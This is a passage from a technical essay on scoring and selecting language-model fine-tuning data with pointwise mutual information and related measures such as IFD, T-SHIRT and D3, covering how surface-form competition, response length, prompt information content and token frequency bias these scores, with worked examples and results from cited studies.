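Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, divide by the marginal for a different reason. One way to get a multiple-choice answer from a language model is to pick the option with the highest likelihood after the question. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model assigns much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. That leaves less for "whirlpool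 bath", so "puddle" can score higher. They call this surface form competition, in which different wordings of one answer share a fixed amount of probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question raises the probability of "bathtub" from 0.003 to 0.3, of "whirlpool bath" from 0.00001 to 0.001, and of "puddle" from 0.0005 to 0.002. Of the two listed options, "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", "puddle" has the higher conditional likelihood. But the question multiplies the probability of both kinds of bath by 100 and that of "puddle" by only 4, so ranking by the ratio puts the right option first even though its wording is rare.

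Their score, domain-conditional PMI, divides an option's likelihood given the prompt by its likelihood after a short cue such as "the answer is:", or "because" when the options are causes. They used a cue because the models' estimates for options with nothing before them varied wildly. They compared the score with raw conditional likelihood and with average log-likelihood per token on eight models: four sizes of GPT-2, starting at 125 million parameters, and four of GPT-3, up to 175 billion. They tested the models on 16 sets of questions from 13 datasets, without worked examples. Domain-conditional PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on the model. The percentage was lowest for the largest model, whose accuracy on six of the sets was as follows.

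| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Average per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

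The ratio fails on HellaSwag and ARC Easy because the marginal likelihood itself helps to identify the correct option, and dividing by it removes that information. In HellaSwag, an earlier model wrote the wrong options, which tend to be on topic but so strange that one can often reject them without reading the passage. In ARC Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, such as the statement that clouds form when "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air". The marginal likelihood is probably also informative for some alignment data, since a fluent response that states a well-known fact in the usual words is often the best one.

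The method also did poorly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The questions were too hard for these models, and scoring answers without the question worked best for six of the eight.

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competition, and tested this by reversing COPA. They put each possible cause first and scored the effect, rather than scoring the two causes after the effect. With only one string to score, there is no competition, and all three methods make identical choices. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of raw likelihood, reversing the questions should have raised it. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. The reversed sentences are also less natural, which may have hidden a benefit. The evidence that the score works on many of these datasets is therefore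 stronger than the evidence that it works by removing competition.

### When the correction fails

Later work found that the benefit depends on the prompt's format. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) showed how to tell when competition between wordings could have changed the answer. If the two leading options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, and all the listed options together have 0.9, only 0.1 is left for other wordings. Even with all of that, the runner-up would have only 0.45 and still lose.

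Listing lettered options in the prompt and scoring only the letters moves nearly all the probability onto the options. In that format, with no worked examples, competition could not have changed the two strongest models' answers on at least 98 percent of questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The correction still changed their answers, mostly for the worse. The table gives MMLU accuracy before and after the correction.

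| Model | Question only | Question with lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie (base model) | 34.0 → 36.4 | 22.8 → 29.7 |
| FLAN-T5 (instruction-tuned) | 34.0 → 39.0 | 53.9 → 37.4 |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 44.9 → 50.7 | 63.8 → 54.0 |

When the prompt contained only the question, the correction helped in nearly every case, including for the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise against it for instruction-tuned models because those models do best when the prompt lists the answer options. That advice applies only weakly to data weighting, because an ordinary prompt doesn't list the responses it might receive. Alignment data therefore resembles the question-only format, where the correction helped.

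Another of their points does carry over. Because PMI is symmetric, the response with the highest PMI is the one that makes the prompt most probable. If an answer is right for many questions, as the standard refusal discussed earlier is, that probability is divided among them, so the answer gets a lower score than an equally correct one that fits only one question.

Researchers also disagree about what to put in the denominator. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when the denominator's prompt kept the list of options than when it used a bare cue. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) argues that the list must be included because a model's preference among option strings changes with the number of options. In the same study, three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0 percent of the time in one comparison and 63.4 percent in another.

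Researchers currently choose a scoring rule for each dataset. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the PMI correction for ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and divides by the number of characters for ARC Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU. This matches the successes and failures that Holtzman and colleagues reported. But choosing this way requires first seeing which rule gives more correct answers, and alignment data has no answer key.

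More recent tests have been less favorable to PMI. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) examined which scoring rules give developers a useful signal during training, using 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion. Among the small models, PMI beat the alternatives in 66 percent of comparisons on how clearly it separated the best model from chance, but in only 18 percent on whether scores rose steadily during training. Among the larger models, its win rate on separation from chance fell to 17 percent. Dividing by the number of characters was the better choice overall at both sizes.

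Three larger models are a small sample, and a score that rises steadily isn't necessarily becoming more accurate. Progress may be uneven because training improves a model's predictions both with and without the question, so the difference between them need not grow. If so, the log-ratio of a training example could also change substantially between two checkpoints of the same scoring model.

The correction can also raise accuracy on some questions while lowering it on others. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about images. Accuracy rose when the shorter option was correct and fell when the longer one was, and the average gain was small or negative.

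### Partial subtraction

Decoders for summaries and document-based answers use a similar subtraction to keep a model faithful to its source. The model predicts each token twice, once with the document in view and once without it. Context-aware decoding gives a token the score

(1 + α) log p(token | with document) − α log p(token | without document)

Dividing the score by 1 + α keeps the same token on top and gives the earlier form, log p(with) − λ log p(without), with λ = α / (1 + α). Setting α to 1 therefore subtracts only half of the context-free log-probability, and no finite α subtracts all of it.

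Suppose a document names a company's new chief executive, Ortiz, but the model learned the previous one, Lind, during training. The last column shows the exponential of the formula's result with α = 0.5.

| Next token | Probability with document | Probability without document | Ratio | Partial subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Ortiz | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 1.79 |
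| A stray token | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

Ordinary decoding would produce "Lind" and the full ratio would produce the stray token, but partial subtraction produces the correct name. The ratio is least trustworthy when both probabilities are tiny, because a small absolute error in either one can change it greatly.

Conditional PMI decoding, a method for summarization, subtracts the marginal log-probability only when the model is uncertain about the next token, on the premise that unsupported statements tend to begin at those points. When the model is confident, subtraction is less useful and can favor an unsuitable token. After "the United", the token "States" might have a probability of 0.98 with the document and 0.97 without it, a ratio of only 1.01. An unsuitable token that the document raised from 0.0001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 10, so the ratio alone would rank it above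 "States".

The second problem largely disappears for data that already exists, because nobody is choosing tokens and "States" only adds 0.01 to the log-ratio of its response. The stray token remains a problem because it would add 6.9, more than twice as much as the correct name.

Full subtraction is safer when every candidate is well formed. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) ranks possible diagnoses for a patient by their log-likelihood per token, minus α times the same quantity without the patient's details, with α set to 1. The candidates come from a fixed list of diagnoses, so subtraction cannot promote garbled text. According to the paper, an α above 1 can still penalize common diagnoses too heavily when they are correct.

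### Comparing scores across prompts

Choosing the best response to each prompt only requires scores that rank that prompt's responses correctly. Filtering or weighting a dataset also requires a score of 10 to mean the same thing for every prompt. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested several scores on both requirements, using 500 mathematics problems and 100 responses to each from the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

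One of Cheng and colleagues' scores is a ratio from contrastive decoding, not the ratio of conditional to marginal likelihood. Contrastive decoding divides the likelihood of a response under a strong model by its likelihood under a weak one. They used the same model for both and made one prediction stronger by adding reasoning to the prompt. They gave the chat model a thinking trace and the base model a short analysis of the problem. The ratio therefore measures how much the reasoning raises the likelihood of the response.

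This ratio was the worst of the scores compared at ranking correct responses above wrong ones within a problem. When it guided a sampling procedure that repeatedly proposes a new response and tends to keep the higher-scoring one, the base model's accuracy fell from 48.8 to 37.9 percent, while the chat model's hardly changed.

To see whether scores were comparable across problems, they pooled all 50,000 responses and computed the rank correlation between score and correctness. The hard problems are those on which fewer than half the responses were correct.

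| Score | Base model, all | Base model, hard | Chat model, all | Chat model, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | 0.338 | 0.111 | 0.493 | 0.154 |
| Conditional likelihood per token | 0.252 | 0.123 | −0.148 | −0.012 |
| Ratio with and without reasoning | 0.036 | −0.042 | −0.323 | −0.020 |
| Model's own verdict on the response | 0.510 | 0.275 | 0.472 | 0.217 |

For the chat model, a higher ratio was associated with wrong responses. Conditional likelihood did well overall, but much of its correlation with correctness came from easy problems, on which the model was confident and usually right. The most consistent score came from asking the model whether the response was correct. These results show that a ratio with a sensible rationale can have no useful relation to correctness. However, they come from one small model and one subject, so they don't establish how other ratios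 behave, and they are not direct evidence against PMI.

PMI has its own problem when used to compare responses across prompts, because it also equals log p(x|y) − log p(x). The log p(x) term is the same for every response to one prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared. Across prompts it can vary by far more than the difference between a good response and a bad one. Suppose a dataset contains two responses to each of two prompts.

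| Prompt | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A short, common question | Correct | 3 |
| A short, common question | Wrong | 1 |
| A long, detailed request | Good | 60 |
| A long, detailed request | Poor | 45 |

This score picks the best response to every prompt, but when used to keep the top half of the data, it keeps the poor response to the long request and discards the correct answer to the short question. This problem would not show up in the accuracy figures for dialogue or multiple choice, because those experiments never compare scores between different prompts.

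This issue is worse for weights than for filters. Cheng and colleagues saw a version of it within single problems when they weighted each response's vote for its final answer in proportion to its score. Because the scores varied over a very wide range, one response could decide the vote.

If a dataset has several responses to each prompt, subtracting the prompt's average score from each response's score removes log p(x) exactly. In the example, the scores become 1 and −1 for the short question and 7.5 and −7.5 for the long request, so a filter that keeps the top half now keeps the better response to each. The spread still differs between prompts, so weights based on these scores would still favor the good response to the long request. Most SFT datasets have only one response per prompt, so subtracting the average would leave every score at zero. One would have to generate more responses,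 which takes much more compute than scoring the existing ones. A preference pair already has two responses to the same prompt, so log p(x) cancels in the difference between their scores.

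## Correcting for response length

Responses in alignment data range from a single word to many thousands of tokens, and every form of the score depends somewhat on length. The summed difference favors long responses because it has more terms. Dividing by the number of tokens favors short ones, because a prompt contains limited information and a long response spreads it over so many tokens that the response can look almost independent of the prompt.

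### The limit set by the prompt

The upper limit on PMI, −log p(x), is the information content of the prompt in nats. For example, a 20-token instruction that a model predicts with a loss of 3 carries 60 nats. If I is the information content of the prompt and T is the number of tokens in the response, the summed difference T × (L(y) − L(y|x)) can be at most I. Dividing by T limits the difference per token, and limits on the two forms of IFD follow:

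L(y) − L(y|x) ≤ I / T

L(y|x) / L(y) ≥ 1 − I / (T × L(y))

exp L(y|x) / exp L(y) ≥ exp(−I / T)

Suppose a 1,000-token response has a loss of 1 nat per token without its prompt, or 1,000 nats in total. A 60-nat prompt can reduce that total by at most 60 nats, so the ratio of losses is at least 0.94, however well the response answers the prompt. A 60-token response with the same loss per token has a total loss of only 60 nats, so its ratio could in principle reach 0. The table gives the strongest dependence each form can show for this prompt.

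| Response length | Summed difference, at most | Difference per token, at most | Ratio of losses, at least | Ratio of perplexities, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.988 |

The summed difference for the 20-token response stops at 20 because a prompt can't remove more loss than the response has. Real responses reveal much less about their prompts per token, so their summed difference usually keeps growing well past 60 tokens.

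A filter that keeps high IFD scores therefore tends to favor long responses to short prompts. The prompt matters because the limit is I / T. A 1,000-token summary of a 5,000-token article can have a low IFD because the article contains thousands of nats of information. A 1,000-token story for "Write a story about a dragon" can't have a low IFD because the prompt contains so little information.

The choice between the summed and per-token difference matters even more when the scores are used to compute weights. Under the formula exp(λ × score) with λ = 0.1, the 1,000-token response in the table, with a summed difference of 60, gets 55 times the weight of the 20-token response, with a summed difference of 20. If the score is the difference per token instead, the 20-token response gets the higher weight, but only by 10 percent.

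Long reasoning traces are the extreme case. Responses in OpenThought3, a collection in *OpenDataArena*, average more than 14,000 tokens. At that length, a problem that carries 200 nats of information about the response can lower the loss by only 0.014 nats per token, so the ratio of perplexities is at least 0.986. An estimation error of 0.015 nats per token could push the ratio for a perfectly relevant response above one, and the usual rule would then discard the response.

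These limits hold exactly only when all the probabilities come from one joint distribution, so an empty-prompt score can violate them. For example, if the missing prompt raises the loss on every token by 0.05, it adds 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the lowest possible ratio of perplexities falls from 0.94 to 0.90. The summed difference then keeps growing with length. One can look for this error by computing −log p(x) with the same model and counting the pairs whose summed difference exceeds that value. This takes one forward pass per prompt.

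### Why the prompt matters less later in a response

The summed difference is a sum of one term per token:

Δ_t = log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Under the true distribution, the average of Δ_t over many pairs is nonnegative at every position, and these averages sum to at most the entropy of the prompts. In long responses, the average Δ_t must therefore eventually approach zero, though it need not fall at every step. When a prompt contains several questions, Δ_t may rise again each time the response turns to the next one.

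The terms shrink because the response reveals the prompt. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally common prompts, each asking for a poem about a different animal, so each prompt carries log 1,000, or 6.9, nats of information. Once the poem mentions a hedgehog, the model can predict the rest about as well without the prompt as with it. A 10-token poem and a 500-token poem both have a PMI of 6.9 nats, but the ratio of perplexities is 0.50 for the short one and 0.99 for the long one.

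Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured how a prompt's influence fades over a response. They had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write 100 tokens of a poem about each of 1,089 animals or pairs of animals. They then computed the probabilities of the same tokens after a different prompt, which either reworded the request or asked for a rating of the poem. The rating prompt changed a token's probability by 0.034 on average, and the reworded request by 0.010. Their fitted curve for the change under the rating prompt falls from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth.

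The influence also declined in four other models, but in two of them, versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, it stayed above the level of the reworded request. Some of a prompt's influence can therefore last well into a response. All the prompts named the animal, so the experiment does not measure the effect of losing the topic, which is probably the largest effect of removing a prompt.

*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato et al., 2024) compares the predictions of LLaVA, a model that describes images, with and without its conditioning input, the image. The two predictions became more alike as the caption grew longer, partly because the caption had already described the scene. After a list of kitchen objects, for example, the word "kitchen" is likely even without the image. But later parts of the captions also named more objects that weren't in the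 image, and Favero and colleagues conclude that the model gradually relied less on the image.

A small Δ_t is correct if the gap closes because the response has revealed the prompt. But if the gap closes because the scoring model makes poor use of a distant prompt, the log-ratio underestimates PMI, and the error is likely to be worst for long responses that return to a detail of the prompt near the end.

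The gap shrinks because the withheld text stays the same while the rest of the context grows. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a reversed setup, which compares predictions from a long preceding text with predictions from only 4,000 tokens of context. In 30,000 documents cut off at 128,000 tokens, the share of tokens that depended on the longer context rose steadily with position, partly because later tokens had more text before them.

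### The length of responses selected by IFD

The limit I / T suggests that selecting for high IFD will select long responses. The best direct evidence comes from *ProDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which selects training examples by how well they match the preferences observed in a target task. *ProDS* plots the response lengths of the top 5 percent of Alpaca, a collection of 52,002 examples, under IFD and under its own method. The responses selected by IFD were longer. However, the plot does not show the lengths for Alpaca as a whole, so the difference may arise partly because the *ProDS* method tends to select short responses, such as "I am ecstatic about my new job."

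Guo and colleagues consider the longer responses a poor match for their target, the WizardLM test set, where the responses GPT-4 preferred were 7 percent shorter than the ones it rejected. To test how much this mattered, they built another 5 percent subset from the longest responses, keeping the same mix of 18 categories. A small Llama model trained on this subset scored 1.028, compared with 1.056 for their original selection. A score of 1 means as many wins as losses against a model trained on all of Alpaca. The gap is about six wins on 218 test prompts, so length seems to have made little difference here.

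A second effect can favor short responses. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) scores examples by how much the log probability of each response token changes after a model trains on a small sample of the target task. It averages these changes over the response, as the difference per token does, and finds that the score favors short examples because an average over few tokens varies more. If the token values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2 for a 25-token response and 0.05 for a 400-token one, so the highest and lowest averages will tend to come from short responses.

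If a filter keeps high IFD scores, the two effects oppose each other, because the limit I / T favors long responses and random variation favors short ones. If a filter keeps strong dependence, both effects favor short responses. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report the correlation between IFD and response length, so anyone using the score should measure it on their own data.

A rank correlation is easy to compute but can miss a relationship that changes direction. *MIRA* (2026), a method for selecting data for a training stage before fine-tuning, instead grouped records by length and compared the normalized scores in each group. A score based on perplexity dropped sharply as records grew longer. Another common score stayed high for short records and collapsed for the longest. The groups were 10,000 tokens wide, far too wide for most response data, but the same check works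 with narrower groups.

### Scoring only the tokens that change

Fu and colleagues designed their selection method, T-SHIRT, partly to deal with tokens that hardly depend on the prompt. They point out that if a prompt raised the log probability of every token by only 0.01, the IFD would be about 0.99. The usual method would rank this prompt-response pair near the top, even though no part of the response depends much on the prompt.

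The method first computes Δ_t for every response token in the dataset and drops the 25 or 50 percent of tokens with the smallest |Δ_t|. It then scores each response as exp(−average Δ_t) over its remaining tokens. Higher scores count as better, as with IFD.

The second stage deals with a different weakness, the score's sensitivity to wording. When Fu and colleagues replaced the word "average" with "mean" in one instruction, the score dropped sharply. They therefore score each pair 30 times with small random changes to the numerical representation of its tokens. They select twice as many pairs as they need by average score, then keep the half whose scores varied least.

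In a simple case, dropping unaffected tokens can remove the effect of length completely. Suppose the prompt raises the log probability of ten tokens by 1 each and leaves the rest unchanged. The ordinary ratio of perplexities is 0.61 if the response has 20 tokens and 0.95 if it has 200. Without the unchanged tokens, the ratio is 0.37 for both responses.

The correction is probably much weaker in practice. As noted earlier, the prompt barely affects 22 percent of tokens when GPT-2 is the scoring model, so the cutoff that drops 25 percent of tokens is probably not far above a change of 0.01. Tokens that change by 0.05 would still count, and a long response can have hundreds of them.

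Fu and colleagues used the method to select 5 percent of Alpaca-GPT-4 and fine-tuned two models on that subset. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 pairs | 42.23 | 52.50 |
| Random 5 percent | 42.99 | 49.70 |
| Top 5 percent by IFD | 46.94 | 56.81 |
| T-SHIRT, keeping 75 percent of tokens | 47.71 | 57.52 |
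| T-SHIRT, keeping 50 percent of tokens | 47.34 | 57.60 |

T-SHIRT beat IFD by 0.4 to 0.8 points, while selecting the longest responses came within 0.12 points of IFD on both models. Only part of T-SHIRT's gain comes from dropping tokens. On six of the benchmarks, dropping tokens without the second stage raised the average by 0.65 points for Llama and 0.30 for Qwen. The second stage alone raised it at least as much, and dropping tokens as well added only 0.07 and 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. Fu and colleagues did not compare the lengths of the selected responses, so it is unclear whether dropping tokens helped by reducing the effect of length.

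The resulting score no longer estimates PMI per token. It also depends on the rest of the dataset, because the cutoff comes from a ranking of all tokens, so adding new examples can change the scores of old ones. A response whose tokens all fall below the cutoff has no score, and one with a single remaining token is scored on that token alone.

### Length bands, regression and opening spans

The simplest correction is to compare each response only with others of similar length. Jain and colleagues sort their examples by length into ten bands with equal numbers of examples, then take the same number of the highest-scoring examples from each band. The selected data then has roughly the same distribution of lengths as the original data. To weight examples instead of selecting them, one can replace each score with its rank within its band.

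Bands require no assumption about how the score depends on length, but they force the filter to keep examples from every band, even if nearly all the responses in one band are poor. They also leave some effect of length within each band, especially the last, which might run from 800 tokens to 10,000. Since the limit is I / T, bands based on the ratio of response length to prompt length may work better than bands based on response length alone.

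Regression avoids the hard edges. One fits a curve that predicts the score from length and uses the amount by which each response exceeds the prediction. For the difference per token, the limit suggests a curve of this form:

expected difference per token = a + b / T

Here b is roughly the total number of nats a typical prompt contributes, and a is the amount that persists at every token, including a constant error from the empty prompt. With a = 0.02 and b = 30, the expected difference is 0.32 for a 100-token response and 0.05 for a 1,000-token response. If prompts vary widely in length, one can replace b with a multiple of each prompt's information content.

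The correction must also adjust for spread, or short responses will still dominate both ends of the ranking. Suppose the difference typically varies by 0.20 around the curve at 100 tokens and by 0.01 at 1,000. A 100-token response with a difference of 0.42 is 0.10 above its expected value, which is half the usual variation. A 1,000-token response with a difference of 0.08 is only 0.03 above, but that is three times the usual variation. Dividing by the spread therefore ranks the long response first. However, dividing by a very small spread magnifies estimation errors, and the curve is least reliable for the longest responses because there are usually few of them.

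A third option is to score only a fixed number of tokens at the start of every response, such as the first 50. The scored spans are then nearly all the same length, and they cover the part where the prompt usually matters most. Scoring a fixed fraction of each response would not correct for length. *Which Long Documents Matter?* scores the front half of each document, which saves computation, but half of a 1,000-token response is still ten times as long as half of a 100-token one.

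Scoring only an opening span fails to catch a response that starts well and then drifts off topic, or one that answers only the first of several questions. It also gives more influence to stock openings and restatements of the prompt, so a response that begins by repeating the question would score very well even if the answer that followed were wrong. An empty prompt is also likely to distort the likelihood most in the opening, so this method needs a better estimate of the marginal than the others do.

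For filtering, length bands are the safest default because they are easy to check and don't depend on the shape of a curve. Regression suits weights better because weights need a continuous score. Neither method can add information that the score lacks, so for responses as long as those in OpenThought3, estimation errors may still determine the ranking, even among responses of the same length.

### When length is useful information

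All of these corrections treat length as a source of error, but long responses are sometimes better training data. Across the datasets in *OpenDataArena*, average response length correlated with the trained model's performance at 0.81 for mathematics, 0.40 overall and −0.29 for code, where concise solutions may be better. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found only a modest correlation between a dataset's average length and performance. Both studies compare whole datasets, which differ in many ways besides length, so neither shows that the longer responses within a dataset are better training data.

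Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared examples within datasets. They sorted two large collections, Natural Instructions and FLAN, by each of four measures, split each ranking into three bins of about equal token count, and fine-tuned two models separately on each bin. The ratio of response length to prompt length predicted training results most consistently, mainly when results were measured by perplexity on held-out examples. Another model's ratings of the trained models' answers overlapped heavily between bins, and each run used only one random seed.

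Necula and colleagues also used a small embedding model to measure the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. Like a log-ratio, this measure is meant to detect whether a response fits its prompt. On Natural Instructions, the bin with the greatest similarity gave good results, and it contained 48.7 percent of the examples with the highest length ratios. On FLAN, the middle bin did best, and it contained 49.2 percent of that dataset's highest length-ratio examples. When they removed those examples from FLAN, the middle bin lost its advantage. When they instead removed the examples with the greatest similarity, the results for the length ratio hardly changed.

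The same could be true of IFD. If prompts carry about the same amount of information per token, the limit I / T is inversely proportional to the length ratio, so a filter for high IFD would tend to select the examples that did well in this study. Its success might then have little to do with how difficult the instructions are to follow. One can test this by selecting data with and without length bands, training on the same number of tokens each time, and comparing the results.

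Matching the number of tokens does not make the comparison entirely fair, because the main training signal in SFT comes from predicting the response, so a bin with short prompts and long responses contains more useful signal. Necula and colleagues think this is probably why the length ratio works, but they warn that the ratio would undervalue short answers that are correct and useful. If long responses do help, it is better to set a separate length target than to let length influence selection through a score meant to measure dependence on the prompt.

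## Correcting for frequency and tokenization

Two responses of the same length can have very different limits on their scores if one is a stock phrase and the other is not. A probability can't exceed one, so log p(y|x) can't exceed zero, and therefore

PMI(x; y) ≤ −log p(y)

The right side is the total loss on the response without its prompt. Unlike the limit set by the prompt, this one holds exactly for any stand-in for the marginal, as long as the same stand-in appears on both sides. If a stock refusal has a total loss of 8 nats without its prompt, it cannot score above 8, even when it is the right reply and the model is certain of it. An answer full of names and figures might have a loss of 120 nats without its prompt, and it would score higher than the refusal if the prompt removed just 7 percent of that loss.

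In an invented example, a refusal has 16 tokens and probability 1 given its prompt. An answer has 40 tokens, and conditioning on its prompt reduces its loss from 120 nats to 100.

| Score | Stock refusal | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summed difference | 8 | 20 |
| Difference per token | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of perplexities | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ratio of losses | 0 | 0.83 |

The summed difference favors the answer, although the prompt leaves most of the answer unexplained and explains the refusal completely. The difference per token is the same for both only because the refusal is shorter. Of the four, only the ratio of losses shows how completely each prompt accounts for its response.

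Real refusals usually score well below 8. In the earlier example, one prompt in ten calls for a refusal and the developer always uses the same sentence, which gives a PMI of 2.3. Suppose the developer instead uses 300 equally common wordings. Each wording then has a marginal likelihood of 1 in 3,000, which raises the limit on its PMI to 8 nats. But its likelihood after a harmful prompt also falls, from 1 to 1 in 300, so its PMI is still 2.3.

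### Normalized PMI

Linguists who computed PMI from word counts had a similar problem with rare words. In 2009 Gerlof Bouma proposed dividing PMI by −log p(x, y), which gives a score of 1 for two words that only occur together and 0 for two that are independent. *Two Roads Diverged* (2016), a study of how Twitter users discuss the Chinese idea of *guanxi*, uses this version because plain PMI is disproportionately high for rare words and has no fixed upper limit.

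Bouma's version suits pairs of words better than prompts and responses. A refusal follows many different prompts, so its score can't come close to 1 with any of them. If both prompts in the table carry 60 nats of information, the refusal scores 8 / 60, or 0.13, and the answer scores 20 / 160, also about 0.13.

Dividing by −log p(y) alone works better here, giving 1 for the refusal and 0.17 for the answer. The result is one minus the ratio of losses:

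1 − L(y|x) / L(y) = (log p(y|x) − log p(y)) / (−log p(y))

The ratio of losses therefore already corrects for rarity. The identity does not hold for the ratio of perplexities, which *CodeACT* (2024), a method for selecting code examples, uses as its IFD score.

*Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke et al., 2021) shows how much this normalization can change a ranking. The paper ranks the labels that an image classifier gave to a large collection of photographs by how much more strongly each was associated with "woman" than with "man". With plain PMI, the top 100 labels were all fairly rare, occurring between 15 and 10,551 times. When PMI was divided by log p(y), the top 100 labels occurred between 35 and 562,445 times.

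The limit on PMI does not explain this result, because p(y) cancels in the difference between a label's PMI with "woman" and its PMI with "man". Aka and colleagues attribute the result to noise, since a rare label can reach the top by occurring with "man" in only one image. A language model's probabilities don't come from counts like these, but they are probably also less reliable for rare text, and normalizing would reduce the influence of those errors.

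Normalization has two drawbacks. The first is that the ratio of losses becomes unstable when the response is almost certain without its prompt. Suppose a block of boilerplate code has a loss of 0.020 nats per token without its prompt and 0.015 with it, so the ratio of losses is 0.75. Overestimating the second figure by 0.004 raises this ratio to 0.95, while the ratio of perplexities only moves from 0.995 to 0.999. Setting a minimum for the denominator can reduce the instability, for example by dividing by 0.1 whenever L(y) is smaller than that.

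The second drawback is that normalization brings back the competition between wordings that PMI removes. A refusal with only one wording scores 2.3 / 2.3, or 1, after normalization. If the developer uses 300 wordings, each one scores 2.3 / 8, or 0.29, even though the prompt calls for a refusal just as clearly. A collection whose refusals vary in wording would therefore look less dependent on its prompts than one that repeats a single sentence.

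### Tokens that many alternatives could replace

Some tokens are hard to predict because many others would have been equally good. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D3*, give the example of a prompt that asks for a random password. Each character of the response has a high loss, but the model has nothing useful to learn from it. A list of common fruits is a milder case, since it can begin with apples or bananas.

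These tokens are about equally unpredictable with and without the prompt, so they mostly cancel in the summed difference but not in the ratio of losses. Suppose a prompt reduces the loss on ten tokens from 3 nats each to 1, which gives a ratio of 0.33. If the response also contains ten random characters, each with a loss of 4.5 nats in both conditions, the ratio rises to (10 + 45) / (30 + 45), or 0.73. The random characters alone would make a filter that keeps high IFD scores more likely to select the response.

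Zhang and colleagues replace the comparison with a different measure of difficulty, which needs no marginal. It starts from the token's loss given the prompt, L_t, and discounts it by the model's uncertainty at that position:

difficulty_t = σ(L_t) × max(1 − H_t / (log V)^β, 0)

Here σ compresses the loss into the range from 0 to 1, and V is the vocabulary size. H_t is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. A smaller β makes the discount stronger. The difficulty of a response is the average over its tokens.

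Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, β is 1, and σ turns a loss of 4.5 into 0.98. If a password character is equally likely to be any of 90 characters, its loss and the entropy are both 4.5, and its difficulty is 0.98 × (1 − 4.5 / 10.4), or 0.55. If another token has the same loss but the model gave all the remaining probability to a single wrong token, the entropy is only 0.06 and the difficulty is 0.97. Zhang and colleagues argue that training should concentrate on the second case because fine-tuning mainly corrects confident mistakes in following instructions.

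The discount is the same whether a token is a free choice or a fact the model hasn't learned. If a model hasn't learned when a battle took place, it will spread its probability over many years, and the correct date will get the same discount as a password character. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they think a small fine-tuning set is a poor way to teach new facts, but the discount would be a mistake for data meant to teach facts.

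Their full method, D3, multiplies difficulty by the distance to the nearest example already selected and by another model's judgment of whether the example is reliable. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5 percent of each of three collections. A judge model then compared the resulting responses with those of a model trained on the whole collection. In the table, 1 means as many wins as losses.

| Selection | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM |
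|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss given the prompt | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Highest IFD | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| D3 without difficulty | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| D3 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

The difficulty score contributes, since removing it lowered performance by 0.10 to 0.19 points. But the table doesn't show how much of that comes from the discount for uncertainty, because it has no version of D3 that uses undiscounted loss and keeps everything else the same. Selecting the examples with the highest loss gave poor results, which is consistent with the problem of replaceable tokens, though high-loss examples may also contain more errors.

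On a fourth collection, sales scripts for the shopping service Taobao Live, the 10 percent of the data that IFD selected scored 0.71 overall, compared with 0.93 for a random 10 percent and 1.11 for D3. A sales pitch can take many forms, so replaceable tokens may have skewed IFD's selection, but the scripts also differ from the other collections in many other ways.

### Refusals, names, code and less common languages

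There is little direct evidence on how particular kinds of response score, so most of what follows is a prediction from the formulas.

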